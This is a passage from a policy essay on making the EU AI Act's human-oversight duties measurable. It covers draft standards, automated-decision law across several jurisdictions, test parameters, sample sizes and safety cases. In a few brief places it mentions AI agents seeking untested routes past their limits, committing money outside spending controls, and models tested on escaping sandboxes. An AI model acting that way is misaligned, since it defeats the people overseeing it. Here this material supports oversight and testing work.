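However, "commensurate" also means that the more dangerous and autonomous a system is, the stronger the measures must be. A provider that can't offer real-time intervention should therefore have to show what replaces it: which limits the robot can't exceed, how well they work, and who reviews and revises them. If the provider can't show that these measures make up for the missing intervention, the robot does not comply even under the lenient reading.

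The bank has a much weaker claim to leniency than the robot's manufacturer. No surgeon could react fast enough to catch a wrong correction, however much money was spent, but the bank could hold every refusal overnight and hire about 32,500 people to read them. It doesn't because that would be absurdly expensive. Regulators can fairly consider cost when deciding what is proportionate, but if they treated it the same as impossibility, any firm could escape real-time oversight by making its system faster. Before accepting a substitute, they should ask why nobody can intervene and whether the firm could slow down the dangerous decisions.

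For now, both readings are arguable. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines, and the Court is unlikely to get a suitable case before the duties apply.

### A draft standard with a clause on infeasibility

Providers may get a practical answer sooner from a draft technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, a companion to the logging draft, prEN 18229-1. The German standards body published CEN's English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

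The full text is for sale, but CEN's table of contents is public. It lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", followed by one on "overload and conflict", so the drafters have clearly considered systems that act faster than people can oversee them.

They also divide oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, which at the bank could mean checking last week's refusals
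- alert-triggered intervention, such as a reviewer opening a file because a monitor flagged it
- continuous monitoring, which resembles the surgeon watching the robot.

Limits set in advance do not appear in any of these headings, though they may appear elsewhere in the draft, such as in the clause on selecting measures. These limits are the only kind of oversight that can affect an emergency brake before it acts. Other headings cover disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias.

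The clause on infeasibility, which fills about a page at most, could allow providers to rely on other measures or require them to redesign the system. Its heading doesn't show which, but it does refer to *technical* infeasibility, and a shortage of clerks wouldn't ordinarily count as technical.

The European Commission says that once it cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, authorities bear the burden of proving that a product which follows the standard breaks the law. A lenient clause in a standard would therefore protect many providers in practice, even though a standard can't change the Act. The Commission reviews each standard against the law before citing it, so it could still refuse to cite one with such a clause.

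An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. A draft from November 2025 was open for comment until 16 February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). As its title indicates, the standard offers guidance, and following it would not in itself create a presumption that a provider complies with EU law.

### Fixed dates and late standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems, such as the bank's, from 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in preparing standards as one reason. But as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready.

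In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the AI standards, adopted exceptional measures to have them available by the end of 2026. If the response to a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, a serious objection to the clause on infeasibility could go unanswered until after publication.

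Even the faster schedule has slipped. CEN now plans to publish the logging standard in May 2027, a year after it sent out the draft. If the oversight standard takes as long, it will appear around August 2027, leaving the bank's provider less than four months to apply it. The Commission would also still need to complete its review.

Official guidelines could fill part of the gap. In its draft of May 2026, the European Commission covers only which systems are high-risk and promises separate guidelines on what their providers and deployers must do. In November the Commission published 43 pages on the Act's duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems need similar guidance on Article 14, with at least one example of a system that nobody can stop in time.

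The bank may also be able to delay compliance. According to Legal 500, the Act will cover a high-risk system in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its model in November 2027 and didn't change the design could stay outside Article 14 for years. If it retrained the model every month, it would have to work out whether this counted as a significant change.

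### Would a rubber stamp do?

Several other laws focus on whether a human took part in a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

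A human reviewer can therefore exempt the bank's decisions from Article 22, but not from the AI Act. This gives the bank a reason to employ someone who simply approves every decision. Europe's data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review to be more than a token gesture.

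In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a German credit agency had supplied a score to a lender, which refused a loan. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not use her rights against the agency, and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The rules on automated decisions therefore still apply to the agency when a clerk at the lender nearly always follows its score. The judgment applies less directly to a bank that uses its own model, where the question is still whether the clerk's review is genuine.

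The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify. It also allows firms to make more decisions by software alone than the GDPR does, provided they offer safeguards such as human review.

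California has the most precise test of human involvement. Under its privacy agency's regulations, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Firms that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations may not apply to much of a bank's loan data, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial-privacy law.

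South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer in approach to the EU's AI Act. Operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that can include loan screening, must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. The Act itself doesn't specify how much a supervisor has to do.

The table applies each test to a clerk who has the power to reject the software's recommendation but signs every refusal without reading it.

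| Law | What it requires of people | Does the clerk satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Effective oversight | No, though she may meet most of Article 26 on paper |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough involvement that the decision isn't "solely" automated | Yes if one reads "solely" literally, but not under the authorities' guidelines |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Almost certainly not, though "meaningful" has no definition |
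| California's regulations | Understanding, analysis and authority | No, because she analyses nothing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Management and supervision of the system | Possibly, on the wording of the Act alone |

If the bank's system fails the GDPR, UK or California test, its decisions count as automated. That doesn't by itself make the system illegal, but the bank needs a legal basis where the law requires one and must respect the rights that come with automated decisions. For a fast system, accepting these duties may be better than employing a clerk to sign the decisions, because human review on request needs far fewer people. If one in a hundred of the 5.2 million people refused each day asked for a review, the bank would need 325 reviewers, each reading 160 files a day, to handle the 52,000 requests.

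Applicants would also choose which files a person reviews, and they sometimes know things no monitor does, such as that a recorded debt belongs to someone else. But people who don't suspect a mistake won't ask. And if an applicant needs the money within two days to keep her flat, the right is of little use to her unless the bank has to answer before then.

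## Specifications that would make the duties testable

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether oversight is effective. With a checklist, an inspector confirms that overseers have had training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right decisions to override.

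Checklists are inexpensive and familiar to auditors, but a firm can tick every box and still catch no errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A hospital that warned its clinicians about this bias would satisfy the checklist even if that figure did not fall.

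Tests measure what matters under the law, but running them takes people trained in psychology or a related field, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. The clerk with 18 seconds for each file, for example, would pass a checklist that covered only training, authority and a working stop button.

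Existing tools tend to be checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act into a catalogue of verification methods and labels each as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. The methods for robustness include stress tests and deliberately injected faults, and an inspector could use similar techniques to test the people who oversee a system.

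Someone has to commit to a pass mark before the test, because even a good test can't show which result is good enough. Suppose a bank's reviewers catch 72% of planted errors. Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is "effective". Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a firm can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could.

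A pass mark turns both duties into statements that an inspector can check. "Oversight is effective" might become "the system stops using a faulty model within 41 minutes of the fault starting". "Decisions are explainable" might become "if we change an application as its refusal letter says to, the model accepts it".

### Nine things to measure

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards should define the parameters and criteria for testing whether oversight works, in tests that involve people where necessary. The table lists nine proposed parameters. An entry marked "synthesis" in the last column adapts an idea from another field or combines several ideas, and is not yet a duty under the AI Act.

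| Parameter and unit | Test | Evidence to file | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction window for each hazard (seconds to days) | Trace past cases or simulated faults from the first detectable sign to the harm | A timeline for each hazard | Synthesis, based on nuclear regulators' "available time" |
| Detection delay (seconds or minutes) | Start faults at random times and time the alerts | Start and alert times for every trial | Existing rule in EU trading; synthesis elsewhere |
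| Stop time at a stated percentile (seconds) | Trigger the stop under heavy load and time the last action that gets through | Every stop time, including failures | Article 14 requires a way to stop; the time limit is a synthesis |
| Seeded faults caught (%) | Plant faults among real cases and count those that the monitor and reviewers together correct | A list of the planted cases, sealed beforehand, and what happened to each | Synthesis, based on fault injection in software |
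| Alerts per reviewer-hour (number) | Divide alerts by the hours that reviewers worked | Alert logs and staff rosters | Synthesis, based on staffing arithmetic |
| Reviewer accuracy (% of errors corrected, % of correct decisions overturned) | Mix known right and wrong decisions into reviewers' queues | Both counts, by shift | Proposal, based on Langer and colleagues; Spain's AI agency recommends a similar exercise |
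| Replay success (%) | Rerun randomly chosen decisions from the log | Original and new outputs, with the model version | Existing rule for replaying orders in trading; synthesis elsewhere |
| Explanation fidelity (%) | Change the inputs that an explanation names and rerun the model | Explanations, changed inputs and new outputs | Synthesis, based on the Court of Justice's "actually applied" |
| Actions barred without prior approval (a list) | Attempt every barred action by several routes | The list, the people who may approve, and the results | Existing rule for biometric matches; synthesis elsewhere |

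Seeded faults test how many errors the monitor flags, while reviewer accuracy measures how many of those flagged errors reviewers correct. If the monitor flags 90% of wrong refusals and reviewers correct 80% of the ones they see, the bank corrects 72% of all wrong refusals. A firm that reported only its reviewers' accuracy would overstate its protection.

A low score doesn't show what to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer who misses a wrong refusal may not have been shown the original payslip, may have overlooked it, or may have misread it. Better software would help in the first case and training in the last, so the firm should record why each planted error got through.

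The fidelity test sets a higher standard for explanations than usual. The catalogue by Buscemi and colleagues includes a check that a system gives understandable explanations using a recognised technique, such as feature attribution. A bank could pass that check by using SHAP and still mislead an applicant about what to change.

### How many trials are enough

The rule for random samples of files also works for stops. A system that stopped only 95% of the time would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 independent trials in a row, so

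59 stops without a failure show at least 95% reliability, with 95% confidence.

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 stops without a failure, and showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995. At ten minutes per trial, the first test takes about ten hours and the second about three weeks of continuous testing. If one trial fails, the totals rise to 93 and about 4,740 trials.

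The same calculation works for a time limit if every stop that takes too long counts as a failure. If all 59 test stops finish within 60 seconds, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops do.

A provider needs a more reliable system than the limit suggests, because one that stops 99% of the time still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. Providers will be tempted to repeat the test, and a system that stops 95% of the time has a 63% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts at the full test. Providers should therefore have to register each test beforehand and file every result.

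The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will need to stop. Fifty-nine successful stops under light load are little evidence that the system will stop under heavy load with one server down.

A test of human reviewers has to allow for some misses. If reviewers catch at least 195 of 300 planted errors, the inspector can be 95% confident that they catch more than 60% of errors of that kind.

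### One page for the credit system

The table is a complete specification for the invented bank. All the limits are invented too, and another bank might defend different ones.

| Item | What the bank declares | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| System | Consumer loans; exact versions of the model and of the simpler fallback formula | Hashes match the outside custodian's copies |
| Person responsible | The chief risk officer, who can switch off the model and doesn't report to the lending business | The officer switches it off in an unannounced drill |
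| Reaction window | 48 hours from a wrongful refusal, after which an applicant may lose a home | Past complaints show no serious harm that came sooner |
| Detection delay | An alert within 40 minutes if a fault wrongly refuses one applicant in 100 | 59 of 59 trials |
| Stop time | The fallback formula takes over within 60 seconds of the alert | 59 of 59 trials, at twice the usual load |
| Correction | New decisions within 24 hours for everyone refused during the fault | One full drill a year |
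| Seeded faults | Monitor and reviewers together correct more than 60% of isolated wrongful refusals within 24 hours | At least 195 of 300 |
| Alert load | At most 20 alerts per reviewer in any hour | No breach in the quarter's records |
| Reviewer accuracy | Reviewers overturn more than 70% of wrong refusals and less than 5% of right ones | At least 224 of 300 wrong ones and at most 8 of 300 right ones |
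| Review on request | A person decides within 24 hours | 59 of 59 randomly chosen requests |
| Replay | The bank can reproduce at least 99% of decisions | 300 of 300 |
| Explanations | At least 99% of refusal letters name a change that would have led to acceptance | 300 of 300 |
| Barred actions | Without a named person's approval: loans above €50,000, and changes to the model or its limits | No success in 59 attempts at each |
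| Known gap | Faults that affect only a small group may last longer than 48 hours | Weekly replays with altered postcodes and gender |
| Evidence | Every trial, including failures, with times, versions and staff rosters | An outside tester checks a random selection |
| Retesting | Every quarter and after each change to the model | The specification expires after a year |

An inspector can check the reaction-window condition by adding up the time limits. Detecting the fault takes up to 40 minutes, stopping the system another minute and making the new decisions 24 hours, so the bank finishes with more than 23 hours to spare. In 41 minutes, the system refuses about 150,000 people, some 4,900 of them wrongly. No team could read all those files in a day, so the fallback formula decides the cases again and people handle the disputed ones.

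The page also makes the bank's choices visible. At the error rate assumed earlier, the limit for seeded faults would let up to 691 wrongful refusals a day go uncorrected unless the applicants asked for a review. A regulator might well reject that figure, but there would be no figure to dispute if the bank had declared only that "trained staff monitor the system".

The reviewers' test is practical for a bank this size. Reading 600 planted files takes 30 hours, a tenth of the total time fifty reviewers spend reading in a day.

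### What changes for the car and the agents

Because the driver can't act in time, the limits that involve people apply to the car's engineers instead. The carmaker can declare how soon the brakes come on, how often they come on for no reason, and how long its engineers take to notice a pattern of false alarms and send out a correction. A tester could check how quickly the engineers notice by hiding such a pattern in the recordings they review each week.

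The car also needs a much larger test, because a single failure can kill. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 emergencies. To show a rate below one in a million, the carmaker would need about three million trials, which is practical only in simulation. It would then have to show that the simulation predicts what happens on a real road.

The list of barred actions matters most for the purchasing agents. The company could bar them from making any payment that breaks its existing limits without a manager's approval. Its stop test would end only when the agents had lost access to the accounts and someone had reconciled every open order. Its replay test would compare many runs instead of requiring one exact match.

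Counting attempts gives weaker evidence about agents because the arithmetic assumes random trials, whereas a capable agent can look for the one route that nobody tried. Testers should therefore use attackers that also look for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents from which they should be isolated. Failure by these teams is better evidence than 59 repetitions of one attempt, but nobody can convert it into a percentage.

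### Who decides what is good enough

A regulator could write the time limits into law, as the EU does with its five seconds for trading alerts and the UN with its ten seconds for a driver to take over. Everyone would know what is required, and an inspector could check compliance just by timing the response. But a limit that suits a credit model would be useless for a surgical robot, and the JRC doubts that standards can prescribe oversight measures for every system.

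Providers could instead declare their own limits and have someone audit them. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, comes close to this. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A bank might declare whatever it already achieves as its limit, or claim that wrongful refusals do no harm for a month. Regulators could require evidence for each reaction window and publish the declarations, so that a bank with much looser limits than its competitors would have to explain why.

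The most flexible form is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer starts the argument when design begins and maintains it until the system goes out of service.

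The purchasing company might claim that its agents can't cost it more than €60,000 between daily reviews. It would argue that every payment passes through software that enforces the budget, and cite the failed attacks on that software as evidence. An inspector could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument, because an agent might commit the company to a €200,000 contract by email without paying anything that day, and tests of the payment software wouldn't reveal this.

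Some AI developers have started to use safety cases for their own models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. An outsider could test whether this happens if OpenAI published the time limit.

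Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the existing work on safety cases for advanced AI, which they say tends to argue that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision.

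Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects reviewers under commercial pressure to fall back on unprincipled judgement, so that companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". His objection concerns the release of frontier models. It is weaker for purchasing agents, because a simple program can cap what they spend, but it still applies to anything they can do that the program doesn't control.

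A combination would work best. The law could set what providers must measure, the required level of confidence and a few absolute prohibitions. Providers would declare the other limits and, for systems like the agents, write a safety case explaining why those limits prevent the harm. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, so the nine measurements should serve as evidence in a safety case without dictating its structure.

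### Who tests, and what follows a failure

Buscemi and colleagues explain that the AI Act lets some providers assess themselves but requires others to use an outside body. Self-assessment is reasonable for a stop time, because anyone can repeat the measurement. It is a poor way to test whether reviewers catch planted errors, because the firm can choose easy ones.

The model's provider could test detection, stopping, replay and explanations before selling the system. The bank would have to test its own reviewers and alert load, because the provider doesn't employ the staff. An independent tester would choose the planted cases and the times of the drills, and the supervisor could repeat any test unannounced.

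The tester would need a copy of the system with its live settings, permission to put test cases into reviewers' queues, and access to logs and rosters. None of the nine measurements requires seeing the model's internal numbers, so trade secrets are a weak excuse for refusing access. The bank would also have to keep the planted applications out of its payments and credit records.

The response to a failure should depend on what failed. If the bank fails the detection or stop test, it should use the fallback formula until it passes. If its reviewers miss too many errors, it could hire more reviewers or stop automatic refusals in the kinds of case the reviewers get wrong. If its letters name changes that wouldn't have helped, it should send a corrected letter to everyone who received a wrong one. Concealing a failed test should bring a heavier penalty than failing it, because the arrangement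 depends on honest records.

A failed test also casts doubt on every decision the software has made since the last successful test. With quarterly tests, the bank might have to recheck about 470 million refusals by software, so it has good reason to test more often than the rules require.

Without waiting for regulators, the bank could attach the specification to its contract with the model's provider and reserve the right to withdraw if the model fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does.

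### Objections to measurable duties

Firms will optimise for whatever an inspector measures. The bank could reduce its alerts per reviewer-hour by making the monitor less sensitive, and its reviewers could catch every planted error by overturning every refusal. The specification guards against both by pairing the measurements, because a less sensitive monitor catches fewer seeded faults and indiscriminate reviewers overturn too many correct decisions. Keeping the test cases secret and varied also helps. The problem is worse when a firm controls the measurement. OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capabilities based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The values it published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

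A deeper objection is that a person's rights don't depend on the bank's error rate. Someone refused because of her nationality suffers the same wrong whether the bank makes one such decision a year or a thousand. This is a decisive reason not to let a firm use a passed test as a defence against her claim, but it doesn't count against testing, since a bank that never counts wrongful refusals protects her no better. Measurement also can't settle what fairness requires. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once, so someone has to choose between them and defend the choice.

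That choice could fall to private bodies. The draft from CEN-CENELEC includes an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which would leave the provider to judge how much interference is acceptable. The JRC says that the Commission's request for standards requires measures to help small firms and civil society take part, but large companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also aim to set up their own safety standards organisation by early 2027. Engineers from these companies may well know best how to time a stop or plant a fault, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful refusals a society should accept. Public authorities should therefore set or approve the limits that affect rights, and publish them free of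 charge.

The time testing takes is a serious problem for small firms. Reading 600 planted files would take the small lender's clerk 30 hours, as long as she normally spends on 15 days of applications. But the lender uses the same model as the bank, so the provider can test the model once and share the results with both. To test its clerk, the lender could plant two wrong refusals a day, which would add six minutes to her work and give about 40 results a month. If she caught 32 of them, her true detection rate would probably be between 65% and 90%. This estimate is imprecise but far better than none, and the lender makes only 40 decisions a day. Vague duties would burden small firms too, since Langer and colleagues expect legal uncertainty to burden businesses without a compliance department most.

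Limits also go out of date, some faster than others. The 48-hour window depends on how landlords treat a late deposit, which a new model won't change. The 40 minutes allowed for detection could soon be too lenient if monitors improve, and a set of planted errors may become too easy. OpenAI wants capability limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows, which is sensible if the evidence for that confidence is public. For the bank, an expiry date forces someone to review each limit every year. The bank should be able to tighten a limit without permission, but should have to show the supervisor new test results before loosening one.
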